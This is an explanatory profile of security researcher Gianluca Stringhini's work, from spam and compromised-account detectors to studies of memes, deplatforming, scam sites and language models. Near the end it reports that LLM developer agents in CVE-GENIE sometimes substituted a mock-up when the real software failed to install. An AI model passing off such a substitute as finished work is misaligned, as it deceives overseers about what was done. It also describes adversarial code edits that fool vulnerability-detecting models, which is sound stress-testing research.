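# Gianluca Stringhini: from cybercrime research at UC Santa Barbara to language models at Boston University

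## Training at UC Santa Barbara and the study of spammers and botnets

Gianluca Stringhini is a computer security researcher and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Boston University. He studies how people misuse online services and builds software to detect it. His early work dealt with botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, for example to send spam. He also studied compromised accounts, which are real people's accounts that an attacker has taken over. After his doctorate he taught in London and then in Boston, where he later turned to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text or computer code in reply to a request. He wrote most of his papers with others, and a colleague or a student often led them.

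Stringhini comes from Genoa and took up security as a student, breaking into systems and entering hacking competitions. According to *Gianluca Stringhini*, Wendy M. Grossman's research portrait on the University College London blog Bentham's Gaze, Christopher Kruegel of UC Santa Barbara, whom he knew by email, offered him an internship. He arrived in 2008, liked the place and stayed for a PhD. The university's hacking team regularly finished near the top of the contest at Defcon, a large hacker convention, and its computer security group, SecLab, worked on malicious software and web security. Kruegel led the group with Giovanni Vigna and Richard Kemmerer, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Web of Deceit*. Kruegel and Vigna became Stringhini's advisers. Researchr's *Gianluca Stringhini*, a profile in his own words, lists a graduate fellowship from Symantec Research Labs in 2012 and his department's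 Outstanding Dissertation Award in 2014.

The dissertation, *Stepping Up the Cybersecurity Game* (2014), is based on the idea that criminals and ordinary users use online services differently because they want different things from them, and that software can learn the difference. A spammer can reword a message, for example, but still has to send it to many strangers. Two of the systems in the thesis work without judging the wording of messages. BotMagnifier exploits the way a botnet's operator divides a list of victims among the infected machines. It identifies the mail servers that known bots contact, then looks for other machines contacting the same ones. EvilCohort groups online accounts that are accessed from the same set of internet addresses.

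### Fake accounts and stolen accounts

For the first of the main studies, *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks*, Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna (2010) set up 900 decoy profiles, 300 each on Facebook, MySpace and Twitter, with names and ages modelled on real users. They never used the profiles to initiate contact, but accepted every friend request and recorded what followed, for twelve months on Facebook and eleven on the other two.

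| Network | Requests received | From spammers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3,831 | 173 |
| MySpace | 22 | 8 |
| Twitter | 397 | 361 |

Spammers sent nine in ten requests on Twitter but fewer than one in twenty on Facebook, because many real people there were collecting friends or mistook a decoy for someone they knew. Facebook also reacted faster to spam accounts, which survived four days on average there and 31 on Twitter. Four fifths of the Facebook spammers worked through the site's mobile version, which let them send friend requests without solving the puzzles meant to keep programs out.

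The three researchers derived six measurable traits from these accounts. Five were how many people an account follows compared with how many follow it back, how many of its messages contain links, how similar its messages are, how many messages it has sent, and how many friends it has. The sixth came from Facebook, where spammers' friends often shared a handful of first names, as if the spammers had worked through a list of names. It proved useless on Twitter, so they dropped it there. They trained a classifier on 500 spam profiles and 500 legitimate ones, ran it on 135,834 Twitter profiles in the spring of 2010, and sent Twitter the 15,932 it flagged. Twitter reported 75 as mistakes and deleted the rest.

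That is an error rate of about half a percent among the flagged accounts, and the evidence is strong because the platform itself checked them. The evidence on missed spammers is weaker. Stringhini and colleagues manually checked 100 profiles that the classifier had passed as legitimate and found that six belonged to spammers. A sample of 100 is too small to establish the rate precisely, but if it held across the whole crawl, the classifier missed about 7,000 spammers.

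A classifier of this kind looks for accounts that have behaved like spammers all along, so it does poorly on an account that was used normally for years and then stolen yesterday. Platforms also need to tell the two apart, because they can delete a fake account, but the owner of a stolen one needs a warning and a new password. In *COMPA*, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) addressed stolen accounts with a program that compares an account's current behavior with its own past behavior rather than with that of spammers.

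COMPA builds a profile from an account's past messages if there are at least ten. The profile records the hour of posting, the application used, the language, the topic (from hashtags), the websites linked to, the users addressed and, on Facebook, how many messages go to people in the same local network. Each new message gets a score between 0 (normal) and 1 (never seen before) on each feature. COMPA then adds up the scores, using weights learned from messages the researchers had labelled by hand.

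In the paper's example for language, a user has written 21 messages, twelve in English and nine in German, an average of 10.5 per language. A new message in English scores 0 because twelve is above the average. One in Russian scores 1. Because nine is below the average, one in German scores one minus German's share of past messages, or about 0.57. If the German message also came from an application the user had never used and linked to an unfamiliar website, and 14 of the 21 earlier messages had no link, the application would score 1 and the link 14/21, or 0.67. The link's score depends on the share of messages without links because a new website is more surprising from someone who seldom posts them. With the weights learned for Twitter (3.3 for the application, 0.96 for the link and 0.58 for the language) and everything else as usual, the total would be about 4.3. The same German message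 from the user's normal application, linking to a familiar site, would total 0.33.

A high score does not prove that an account has been taken over, because people also change their habits when they buy new phones or take up new interests. When Egele and colleagues profiled 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter users, 4% of the latest messages deviated from their sender's profile, and the researchers found no sign of a takeover that the full system had missed. COMPA therefore groups messages from the same hour that share four consecutive words or a link, and raises an alarm only if enough messages in a group deviate from their own senders' profiles. The required share is the larger of 0.1 and 0.82 − 0.005*n*, where *n* is the number of messages in the group. In a group of ten, more than 77% must deviate; the threshold falls to 10% at 144 messages and stays there for larger groups.

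The team ran the program on 1.4 billion tweets from the summer of 2011. When it grouped tweets by shared text, it flagged 343,229 accounts, and the researchers counted 12,382 of these (3.6%) as errors. When it grouped them by shared links, it flagged 54,907 accounts, with 3.8% errors. The paper reports 383,613 compromised accounts, which is the sum of the two counts minus the errors. Because the two kinds of group overlapped considerably, that figure may count some accounts twice. On 106 million older Facebook posts, the program flagged 11,499 accounts, again with 3.6% errors, but only after the team had removed six popular applications that set off false alarms, including the game Mafia Wars.

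These error rates depend on the researchers' own reading of the messages, but a separate check supports them. Three months later, 76% of the flagged tweets had disappeared, compared with 18% of tweets from groups that COMPA had judged harmless, yet 96% of the flagged accounts still existed. This would be expected if the accounts had been hacked and their owners, or Twitter, had then deleted the tweets.

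### Malicious pages, judged from the road to them

Web pages that infect their visitors are also disguised. Attackers scramble the code, and many use cloaking, which shows the attack only to browsers it can infect and sends everyone else, including security companies, to something harmless. *Shady Paths* (Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna, 2013) presents SpiderWeb, a system that examines how people reached a page instead of the page itself.

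A click often passes through several addresses before it reaches a page. SpiderWeb collects these redirection chains from many users, combines those that end at the same place into a graph, and computes 28 features of the graph and its users. Legitimate chains tend to stay in one country and often pass through the same site twice, as when a login page returns users to where they started. Malicious chains move between countries and websites, frequently run through a common hub, and deliver visitors with suspiciously uniform software. Cloaking therefore leaves evidence in the mix of visitors, even though it defeats programs that inspect the page.

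The data consisted of 388,098 chains that customers of an anti-virus company had contributed over two months in 2012. In tests on labelled examples, SpiderWeb caught 83% of the malicious graphs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Without the features describing the graph as a whole, it caught only 33%, so detection depended mostly on the shape of the route. But the tests covered only 196 graphs, 25 of them malicious. When Stringhini and colleagues required at least six distinct chains per graph instead of four, SpiderWeb made no errors, but only three malicious examples remained.

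On the full data, SpiderWeb flagged 3,368 addresses, including 778 that the anti-virus company had missed; the researchers could not confirm 51 of those. It also missed more than 500 that the company had caught, mostly because too few people had visited them. SpiderWeb can detect a malicious page only after some users have visited it. In a simulation of live use, the system would have blocked 93% of 10,914 visits to malicious pages, but the simulation covered only pages that SpiderWeb had already identified.

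### Inside the spam trade

All three detectors rely on what can be seen from outside a criminal operation, but in August 2010 the Santa Barbara group and its partners obtained data from inside one. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues (2011) describe how they traced 30 servers that controlled Cutwail, a botnet that by one estimate sent nearly half the world's spam at its peak in 2009. They asked the hosting companies to shut the servers down. More than 20 went offline, and some of the companies handed over the contents of 16, including 24 databases in which the operators had kept detailed records.

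The databases recorded 1.7 trillion attempts to send a message since June 2009. Mail servers accepted about 517 billion, or 30.3%, and filters on the receiving end will have stopped many of those. More than half of the failed attempts were to addresses that did not exist. Three quarters of the infected machines were on a public blacklist within six hours of coming online.

Cutwail's operators rented out their servers, and some customers sent spam far more efficiently than others. The largest customer had eight installations and more than two million infected machines, but sent only about 2,600 messages a day from each active machine. Another, with one installation and about 22,000 machines, sent 342,000 a day from each. Stone-Gross and colleagues attributed the difference to successful customers having their own lists of valid addresses and giving each machine a larger share of the work,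 so that fewer sat idle. The largest customer seems to have used the stock lists.

The team took prices from a copy of Spamdot.biz, a closed forum for spammers. A million email addresses cost $25 to $50. A thousand infected computers cost $13 in Asia and $125 in the United States, although Cutwail's records showed that location made little difference to how well a machine sent spam. Bentham's Gaze reports that a later analysis of the same botnet found that the most successful spammers bought the cheapest machines. The researchers estimated the Cutwail gang's profit over the period at $1.7 million to $4.2 million. The lower figure nearly equals the price of sending 517 billion messages at the forum's bulk rate of $10,000 a month for 100 million messages a day, which suggests that it reflects revenue more than profit.

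The rented servers did not show how the various specialists dealt with one another. In *The Harvester, the Botmaster, and the Spammer*, Stringhini, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2014) tried to trace the whole supply chain with trap email addresses. They put these on web pages and generated a new one for every visit, so they could trace any spam an address received to the visitor who had collected it. Botnets differ slightly in how their programs communicate with a mail server, and the researchers used these "dialects" to identify which botnet had delivered each message. They grouped the messages into campaigns by similar subject lines, senders and links.

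Over five months, the traps received 2,197 messages and attracted nine address collectors, or harvesters. The most productive harvester gathered 415 addresses using only three machines. Several spammers used its list, a sign that the harvester was selling it. Spammers kept using the same botnet and list for long periods, even years. Stringhini and colleagues read this as customer loyalty in a business that depends on reputation, and concluded that shutting down a botnet should hurt its customers badly.

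The researchers acknowledge that their data set is small and shows only correlations. The evidence for the finding about loyalty is even weaker. More than half of the delivered messages came from MyDoom, which the team excluded because the label was too broad, leaving three botnets. The team also attributed two campaigns to the same spammer only if they shared both a botnet and an address list, so someone who ran different campaigns on two botnets would have been counted as two people.

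### Criminals who adapt

Each of these studies covers only the criminals its method could detect. The decoys caught spammers who approach strangers. The Cutwail servers, perhaps half to two thirds of those then active, held the records of a single botnet. The data leave out anyone who avoided the traps, and there is no way to tell from them how many did. Attackers can also read the published research. Egele and colleagues note that an attacker could evade their system by studying and imitating the victim's habits, or by varying the messages so much that they never form a group.

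Stringhini answers that he builds on elements that criminals "cannot really change" without making their business less profitable. If they evade detection but lose speed and money, he told Bentham's Gaze, "That's still sort of a win for us." The papers lend the argument some support. Twitter, not the sender, labeled each tweet with the application that produced it, so a spammer who wanted to pass for an iPhone user would have needed actual iPhones. An attacker who stops cloaking in order to evade SpiderWeb exposes his code to every researcher who visits.

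The answer is persuasive for mass spam, where margins are thin and any extra work is multiplied by the number of victims, but much less so for an intruder who wants one account. Reading one victim's history takes little effort, and a single false message gives COMPA no group of similar messages to detect. In July 2011 hijackers used a Fox News account to announce the assassination of President Obama, and COMPA did not see enough similar messages to react. When run on the account manually, it found the tweets abnormal in everything but language. Stringhini later ran it on a tweet that hackers had sent from the Associated Press's account, and told Threatpost, in *Two-Factor Authentication No Cure-All for Twitter Security Woes*, that the system rated it "very anomalous". Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, extended the method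 to such takeovers of single prominent accounts. In both news cases, though, the messages were very different from the account's usual ones, so they don't show whether the method would catch an attacker who imitates the account's habits.

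## University College London, Boston University and the iDRAMA Lab

Stringhini moved to University College London (UCL) in 2014 and taught there for four years in a post shared between the departments of Computer Science and of Security and Crime Science. He left as an associate professor (often called a senior lecturer at British universities), according to a Boston University faculty page. In September 2018 he joined Boston University's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering as an assistant professor, and by 2023 he was an associate professor. His own page lists him as co-director of the university's Security Lab, SeclaBU (not the SecLab in Santa Barbara), and as a Distinguished Faculty Fellow of the College of Engineering. By June 2026 he was also his department's associate chair for undergraduate programs, according to Boston University's *Gianluca Stringhini, PhD*.

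According to an earlier university profile, Stringhini received a Google Faculty Research Award in 2015 and a Facebook Secure the Internet grant in 2018. In 2020 he received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for promising junior faculty. Boston University's engineering college also gave him its Early Career Excellence in Research Award. He lists eight best or distinguished paper awards, seven of them since 2014, and names the National Science Foundation, Google and OpenAI as funders.

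### From fraud to harassment

At UCL, Stringhini began working with his colleague Emiliano De Cristofaro and with Jeremy Blackburn, who is now at Binghamton University and later worked with him on a tool for catching invented references. The publication list of De Cristofaro's SPA Lab includes papers by the three from 2017 onward. Two of the 2017 papers were about GamerGate, a harassment campaign against women in video gaming. Another, written with Savvas Zannettou, traced how news links spread from one online community to another.

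This circle became the iDRAMA Lab, short for International Data-driven Research for Advanced Modeling and Analysis. Its members call it a "meta-lab", an international group of researchers who know each other well and keep their posts at different institutions. The lab's members study harassment, hate speech, extremism and disinformation, including campaigns run by governments. For a 2021 study, Neuroscience News' *Users Banned From Social Platforms Go Elsewhere With Increased Toxicity* lists collaborators at Binghamton University, Boston University, UCL and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany.

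Stringhini described the new subject as "more nuanced and human-driven" in Boston University's *Inside the Mind of an Internet-Safety Vanguard*. His early detectors could exploit the regular habits of the programs that send spam, but abuse is written by people, each in their own words. The group continued to look at who posts, when, and where the same thing turns up next, as well as at the text. Its results were harder to check, because Twitter could confirm that an account was a spammer, but whether a post is toxic is a matter of judgement. The researchers usually left that judgement to a Google program called Perspective.

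The people Stringhini now studied also retaliated. He told the university that trolls had edited his picture into "all sorts of unsavory poses" and sent him threatening emails. In 2021 he, Blackburn, De Cristofaro and others published a study of researchers who had suffered such harassment.

### Where memes come from

/pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, and The_Donald, a Reddit community of Donald Trump's supporters, had a reputation for making memes and pushing them onto the rest of the internet. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) examined that reputation in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, using 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts. The posts were from July 2016 to July 2017 and came from Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab, a social network with little moderation.

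Their software reduced each image to a fingerprint of 64 elements, so that similar-looking images had similar fingerprints. It grouped the images from /pol/, The_Donald and Gab into clusters and named each cluster by comparing it with Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes. Three of the researchers checked 200 clusters and judged 89% of the labels correct. The software then searched Twitter and the rest of Reddit for the same images.

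To estimate who had copied whom, the team used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Each community posts a given meme at some background rate, and a post in one community can raise the rate in all of them. When the meme appears on Twitter, the model divides the credit between Twitter's own background rate and recent posts elsewhere, in proportion to how much each contributed to Twitter's posting rate at that moment. Earlier posts in a chain also get credit, so if a post on /pol/ prompted one on Reddit, which prompted a tweet, /pol/ gets part of the credit for the tweet.

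| Community | Meme posts | Posts caused elsewhere, per 100 meme posts |
|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 |
| Reddit without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 |

By volume, /pol/ was the largest outside influence on Reddit, The_Donald and Gab, while Reddit had the most influence on Twitter. Zannettou and colleagues conclude that /pol/ was the most influential community overall, but that depends on the counting method, because multiplying the two columns gives about 69,000 posts caused elsewhere for /pol/ and 72,000 for Reddit. The_Donald's efficiency, nearly four times that of the rest of Reddit, is a clearer result. Racist memes spread less well than other memes from both fringe communities. By the model's estimate, every 100 racist memes posted on The_Donald caused 23 posts elsewhere, compared with 46 for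 other memes. For /pol/, the figures were 1.1 and 4.5.

The researchers inferred all of this from timing. They acknowledge that they do not know where anyone saw a meme, only how probable each source is. If a picture started on Facebook, which the data leave out, and reached /pol/ an hour before it reached Twitter, the model could wrongly attribute tweets to /pol/'s influence. The Twitter data came from a 1% sample, so the earliest tweets of a meme will often be missing. The data also exclude memes that never appeared in the three fringe communities. The_Donald's lead is probably too large for these gaps to explain, but the exact shares are less reliable.

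### Predicting a raid

Users of /pol/ also organized raids. One would post a link to a YouTube video, sometimes with the words "you know what to do", and others would fill its comments with abuse and return to the thread to boast. In *You Know What to Do*, presented in 2019, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which videos would attract a raid. They used only information available when a video is uploaded: metadata such as its title, description and tags, its thumbnail, and the words spoken in it.

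They had 428 raided videos from the summer of 2016. An earlier study had identified these by their high rate of hateful comments and the close match in time between the comments and the thread on /pol/. For comparison, they used 789 videos that /pol/ users had linked to but not raided, and 14,444 others from YouTube in the same categories.

Given one raided video and one that had not been raided, the classifier rated the raided one as riskier 94% of the time. It flagged 88% of the raided videos in the test. But only 85 of the 14,975 test videos had been raided, so about 97 of every 100 flagged videos were false alarms. Raids are presumably much rarer on YouTube as a whole than in the test, so the proportion of false alarms there would be higher. Mariconti and colleagues estimate that YouTube would have to take some action on 16% of videos. They propose using the system as a first filter,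 with other tools to check whether a raid is under way.

The classifier did less well at the harder task of distinguishing raided videos from others that /pol/ users had linked to. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time, and about one in three of its warnings was right. In the main test, the title and other details carried 98% of the weight in the combined decision. Words such as "police" and "lives", the latter probably from Black Lives Matter, distinguished the raided videos. The classifier was trained on the quarrels of one summer, and the researchers accept that they might have to retrain it with new examples as the quarrels change.

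Boston University describes the 2019 tool as one that detects a pattern of posting and cross-posting before an attack, but the published classifier evaluated the video and used no data from other sites. TubeRaider (2024), a later system from the group, attributes raids to the communities they came from.

### After a ban

Removal plainly works for spam. "If you don't see spam in your email anymore, that's good," Stringhini told the university. But people can regroup after a ban. He thinks deplatforming, the banning of a person or community from a platform, reduces the number of others who see the content, but that only the most committed members move to a new site, and they "become more active, they become more toxic." Mantica reports in *How do memes and misinformation “go viral” online?* that he gave much the same answer to questions on Reddit, and added that some might return under false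 accounts to attack the community that had banned them.

The strongest evidence about deplatforming concerns its effect on audience. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) looked for people suspended from Twitter or Reddit who had accounts on Gab. They matched accounts by username and trained a classifier, 94.5% accurate, to decide whether a pair belonged to one person. They found 3,074 pairs for Twitter and 5,216 for Reddit. The Twitter accounts had averaged 7,764 followers, compared with 167 for their counterparts on Gab. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) studied better-known people and found that attention to influencers also fell after both temporary and permanent bans.

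Whole communities also shrink when they change platforms. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two that left Reddit for their own websites. The_Donald moved in February 2020, when Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. Incels, a community of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, moved when Reddit banned it in November 2017. The researchers analyzed more than six million posts by 138,000 users, from 120 days before each move to 120 days after. They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move, and measured the jump between the lines.

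Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average at The_Donald and by 73% at Incels. Fewer people posted and fewer newcomers arrived. Posting at The_Donald later rose fast enough to cancel the fall within four months, but much of the rise followed the police killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. When the last weeks of data, after the killing, are excluded, there was no significant recovery.

### Did the movers become more active and more toxic?

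Daily posts per active user were higher on both new sites than before, by 31% at The_Donald and 123% at Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that this was because the most active users had moved, which makes the increase weaker evidence for Stringhini's claim about activity. They identified 8,651 members of The_Donald and 286 of Incels who had kept their usernames. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, where those in The_Donald had averaged 127 posts over the four months, against 37 for all users. After the move, the typical one posted about 43% less at The_Donald and 31% less at Incels.

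The most active quarter of these users cut their posting by about 75%, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. The researchers took this as a sign that the move had not energized a core of committed users. However, some of this pattern would appear without any ban, because people selected for being exceptionally active over four months tend to be less active in the next four.

Ali and colleagues found that individuals posted more often after they moved to Gab, but their Twitter data were incomplete. The team had to rely on public archives and recovered about a million tweets from 4,790 suspended accounts, roughly 200 each, although the accounts in the study had posted some 51,000 times on average. If the team calculated daily posting rates from the archived tweets, those rates understate how active people had been. The Reddit archive is more complete, and the increase for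 Reddit users was smaller. It is therefore unsettled whether a ban makes people more active, and the two studies behind Stringhini's summary suggest different answers.

The findings on toxicity are mixed as well:

| Who moved | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| The_Donald | Clear rise |
| Incels | No significant change |
| Individuals, Reddit to Gab | Rise |
| Individuals, Twitter to Gab | About 60% slightly less toxic, 20% much more |

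For The_Donald, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at posts that mentioned the community's favorite targets, such as leftists. The share that Perspective rated as toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. It then declined gradually, at a pace that would cancel most of the jump within the 120 days. Among users who had kept their usernames, there was no significant decline. The toxic share rose by about a third among those of them who had at least one toxic post both before and after.

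These are measurement studies, in which researchers record what happens on working systems without intervening, so they could not ban a random half of a community and compare it with the rest. There is still good evidence that Reddit's action caused the fall in activity, because the fall was large, coincided with the action and occurred in two communities more than two years apart. The cause of the rise in toxicity is less clear. The increases at The_Donald remained when the researchers left out the weeks after Floyd's death, but the study had no comparable community that stayed on Reddit through the same months, which included the start of the pandemic. The new site also lacked Reddit's moderation, so people may have written what they would once have held back, with no change in their views. The researchers themselves suggest that the loss of moderation explains the rise. In the Gab study,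 nobody outside the platforms knew why each account had been suspended, and a seller of fraudulent links might react to a ban quite differently from a racist.

A smaller but angrier community may still do less harm. If the toxic share of posts at The_Donald rose by 42% while the total number of posts fell by 55%, the number of toxic posts dropped by about a third right after the move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open how this affects harm offline. They advise acting early, because a ban halts a community's growth and a small community has fewer members who could follow it to a new site.

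Platforms can also leave a post up and attach a warning, which researchers call soft moderation. Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBRETTA*, built a system for this on Twitter using "learning to rank", a technique that trains a program to order candidates by relevance. Because the system needs only the text of posts, the researchers expected it to work on Facebook and Reddit too. They also planned to use the claims it identifies to write more informative warnings. Two papers followed in 2024, one of them on misleading images. Unlike a ban, a warning gives nobody a reason to move to another site, but it also leaves the audience in place, and the best-supported effect of bans is on audiences.

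### Finding scams before the victims do

Stringhini has continued to study fraud. The dblp bibliography lists papers with colleagues on dating scams in 2020, stolen Facebook accounts in 2021 and browsers built for fraudsters in 2024. *LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) addresses a weakness in programs that recognize scam shops. These programs are accurate, but someone has to give them a website to check, and that person is often a victim. SpiderWeb, Stringhini's early detector of malicious pages, had a similar weakness because it could act only after people had visited a page.

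Search engines can turn up candidate scam sites if the queries are well chosen. Paudel and Stringhini score a query by its "toxicity", the share of its results that are scams. In their example, "Double my bitcoin quickly" returned six scam sites among 20 results on Bing, a toxicity of 0.3, while "safe ways to buy bitcoins" returned two, or 0.1.

The researchers began with 1,663 scam sites that were live in March 2024 and used Google's advertising service to get suggested search terms for each, about 1.5 million in total. A language model removed terms containing brand names, which mostly lead to the real company, leaving 1.2 million. To identify scams in the search results, they built a classifier that uses 103 features of a website, such as the age of its address, its links to social media and whether its owner registered it cheaply. In tests, 98% of the sites it labeled as scams were scams,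 and it detected 96.5% of the scams present.

Searching for every term would take too many resources, so LOKI predicts a query's toxicity from its words. It is trained on both the words and the search results for each query, but needs only the words afterward. This method, called learning under privileged information, allows LOKI to rank a huge list of queries before anyone runs a search. Simple rules had been a poor substitute. In five scam categories, from fashion to pets, terms that few advertisers compete for returned 10% to 21% scam sites, while the most toxic terms in each category returned 20% to 39%.

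LOKI found scams at 20.58 times the rate of the older methods across ten categories, and its queries led to 52,493 previously unreported scam sites, more than 30 for each starting site. It also worked on kinds of scam absent from its training. The paper won a distinguished paper award in 2026 at NDSS, a leading security conference. A Boston University notice gives the year as 2025, but the paper is in the 2026 proceedings.

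The number of scam shops found depends on the classifier that judged the sites. Its examples of honest businesses were the top 40 in each category on the review site Trustpilot, all with a steady flow of customer reviews. Search results contain many obscure but honest shops that resemble these less, so the rate of false alarms may be higher in use than in the tests. The approach should be hard to evade, for the reason Stringhini gave about spammers. A scam shop that relies on search traffic can hide from LOKI only by dropping out of the results for the terms its victims type.

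## Testing whether language models can find security flaws

Stringhini had been studying language models for about three years when he used one in LOKI. He began studying them through his research on online abuse. Developers train chatbots on conversations copied from the internet, so a chatbot can pick up the habits of the communities that he and the iDRAMA Lab had been measuring.

### Toxic replies from chatbots

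In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) tested two public chatbots: TwitterBot, which its developers had tuned on tweets, and a small version of BlenderBot. They gave the chatbots a million comments from 4chan's /pol/ board and a million from four Reddit communities, and scored every comment and reply with Google's Perspective. Unlike in the group's measurement studies, the researchers chose the input, so they could compare how the two chatbots replied to the same comments.

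BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 8.4% of comments from /pol/, and TwitterBot to 7.0%. For comments from Reddit's politics community, the worst of the four, the rates were 2.0% and 3.6%. More than half of BlenderBot's toxic replies to /pol/ followed comments that Perspective had rated harmless, but mostly because there were more harmless comments. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 11% of toxic comments and 7% of harmless ones.

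Many of the harmless-looking triggers were questions, often about race, gender or politics. Si and colleagues trained another language model to write more of them, and its messages provoked toxic replies from three further chatbots up to 10.7% of the time. A filter brought the rate below 4% but made the chatbots much less useful. The researchers used Perspective to judge which messages were harmless, so some of the triggers may have been abuse in terms the program did not detect.

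### SecLLMHolmes

Computer code allows a firmer test than conversation, because a program either contains a particular vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) or does not. Saad Ullah, a doctoral student of Stringhini's, led a study of whether language models can tell if a program is vulnerable, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran their test, SecLLMHolmes, on eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM2, three of Meta's CodeLlama, and StarChat.

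The test has 228 code samples:

| Samples | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 48 | Eight common kinds of flaw at three levels of difficulty, each in a flawed and a repaired version |
| Real | 30 | 15 flaws from four open-source projects, before and after repair |
| Altered | 150 | Hand-written samples with small edits |

The real flaws all came from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that numbers known vulnerabilities. The team picked entries from 2023, after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorized the answers.

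The 17 prompts ranged from a plain question about one kind of flaw to longer instructions. Some told the model to act as a security expert, some supplied a definition or worked examples, and some asked for the steps that human experts follow.

The repaired versions matter because a model that calls all code vulnerable will find every flaw but get only half of the paired samples right. The team also graded the models' explanations against short ones that security experts wrote for each sample. Software compared the two by shared words, by similarity of meaning and by asking GPT-4, and an explanation passed if at least two of the three methods found a match. GPT-4 was also one of the models being tested, but when the researchers checked its grading of 50 explanations by hand, it was right on 48. In a separate check of 100 examples, the combined method passed seven that it should have failed.

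One of the hand-written programs converts text that a user types into a form suitable for a web page. It refuses text of 32 characters or more and sets aside 129 places in memory for the result, four for each of 32 characters and one for an end mark. But it replaces every ampersand with five characters. A user who types 31 ampersands therefore produces 155 characters, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next in memory. The team asked five models the plain question about this program ten times, and did the same for the repaired version:

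| Model | Flawed version: correct answers | Repaired version: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM2 (chat) | 10 | 0 |
| PaLM2 (code) | 9 | 0 |
| CodeLlama (largest) | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 10 |

None of the five models could tell the two versions apart. Three called nearly everything vulnerable, and the two OpenAI models called everything safe. The models did better on a second pair, which tested a flaw in how a Python program queries a database. Four of the five were right about both versions every time.

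All of these models also changed their verdict on at least one test when it was repeated at the recommended randomness setting, and GPT-4 and one PaLM2 model still did so with the setting at zero. When the prompt cast GPT-4 as a helpful assistant, it found the ampersand flaw in six of ten runs at the recommended setting and eight of ten at zero.

The PaLM2 chat model correctly classified the flawed program as vulnerable, but it wrongly attributed the flaw to text of more than 32 characters, which the program rejects. A test that graded only verdicts would have counted this answer as a success. When the researchers then inserted blank space into the program, which has no effect on how it runs, the model answered that there was enough room in memory and no flaw.

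Renaming functions and variables or adding library functions (ready-made routines) could cause PaLM2 to give wrong answers in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%. With the plain question, renaming a flawed function "non_vulnerable" changed CodeLlama's answer from right to wrong in nine of twelve samples.

GPT-4 was more robust than the 17% figure suggests. With its best prompt, which included worked examples, it never switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the 84 samples with trivial edits, such as added blank space or random names. It made that switch ten times, all on the 66 samples that the team had designed to mislead, for instance by adding a safety routine where it does nothing. Some of those edits might also fool a hurried programmer, but the study didn't test people for comparison. GPT-4 also sometimes changed its answer on unedited code, so a few of the errors may be due to chance.

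GPT-4 got between 27 and 43 of the 48 hand-written samples right, depending on the prompt. The top score is the best of 17 attempts on the same samples, so it probably slightly overstates GPT-4's ability. No prompt was best for every model. On the real projects, all the models got several cases wrong and frequently flagged repaired code as flawed, and the worked examples stopped helping. These tests were easier than a real audit in that the researchers had cut the files down to the relevant functions and the prompt named the kind of flaw to look for, but harder in that the models couldn't run the code.

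The team first posted the paper in December 2023 as *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities? Not Yet*. For its publication at a leading security conference in 2024, "Not Yet" was changed to "Cannot Reliably", with "(Yet?)" at the end. The weaker claim fits the results better, since the models often succeeded but were unreliable.

The work attracted support from OpenAI, whose models it had tested. The company's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) lists a project by Ullah, Stringhini and their Boston colleague Ayse Coskun to make language models better at detecting and fixing vulnerabilities in code. OpenAI awards these grants in $10,000 increments from a $1 million fund, partly as credit for using its models. The SecLLMHolmes paper lists support from the National Science Foundation and a research program of the software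 company Red Hat.

### Reproducing known flaws

CVE entries are written so that administrators know what to update. They often leave out the vulnerable code, the setup in which the flaw appears and a working demonstration, all of which researchers need to test a detector on real flaws. Supplying these by hand is slow. In one earlier effort, 43 security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, about ten hours each.

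Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, automated the job with a system called CVE-GENIE. Kruegel and Vigna, Stringhini's doctoral advisers, are among the co-authors, and Stringhini lists the paper for the 2026 edition of CCS, a major security conference. The system consists of LLM agents, which are language models with tools, such as a command line, that carry out a task in several steps. It has four modules:

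1. The Processor downloads the vulnerable version of the software and condenses the CVE entry, the security advisories and the repair into a summary.
2. The Builder installs that version and gets it running.
3. The Exploiter writes a short program that triggers the flaw.
4. The Verifier writes a check that confirms whether the program really triggered it.

In the last three modules, a "developer" agent does the work, and a "critic" agent reviews it and sends back objections. The critics look for specific faults the team had seen in trials. For example, when an installation failed, a developer agent sometimes built a mock-up of the software and used that instead.

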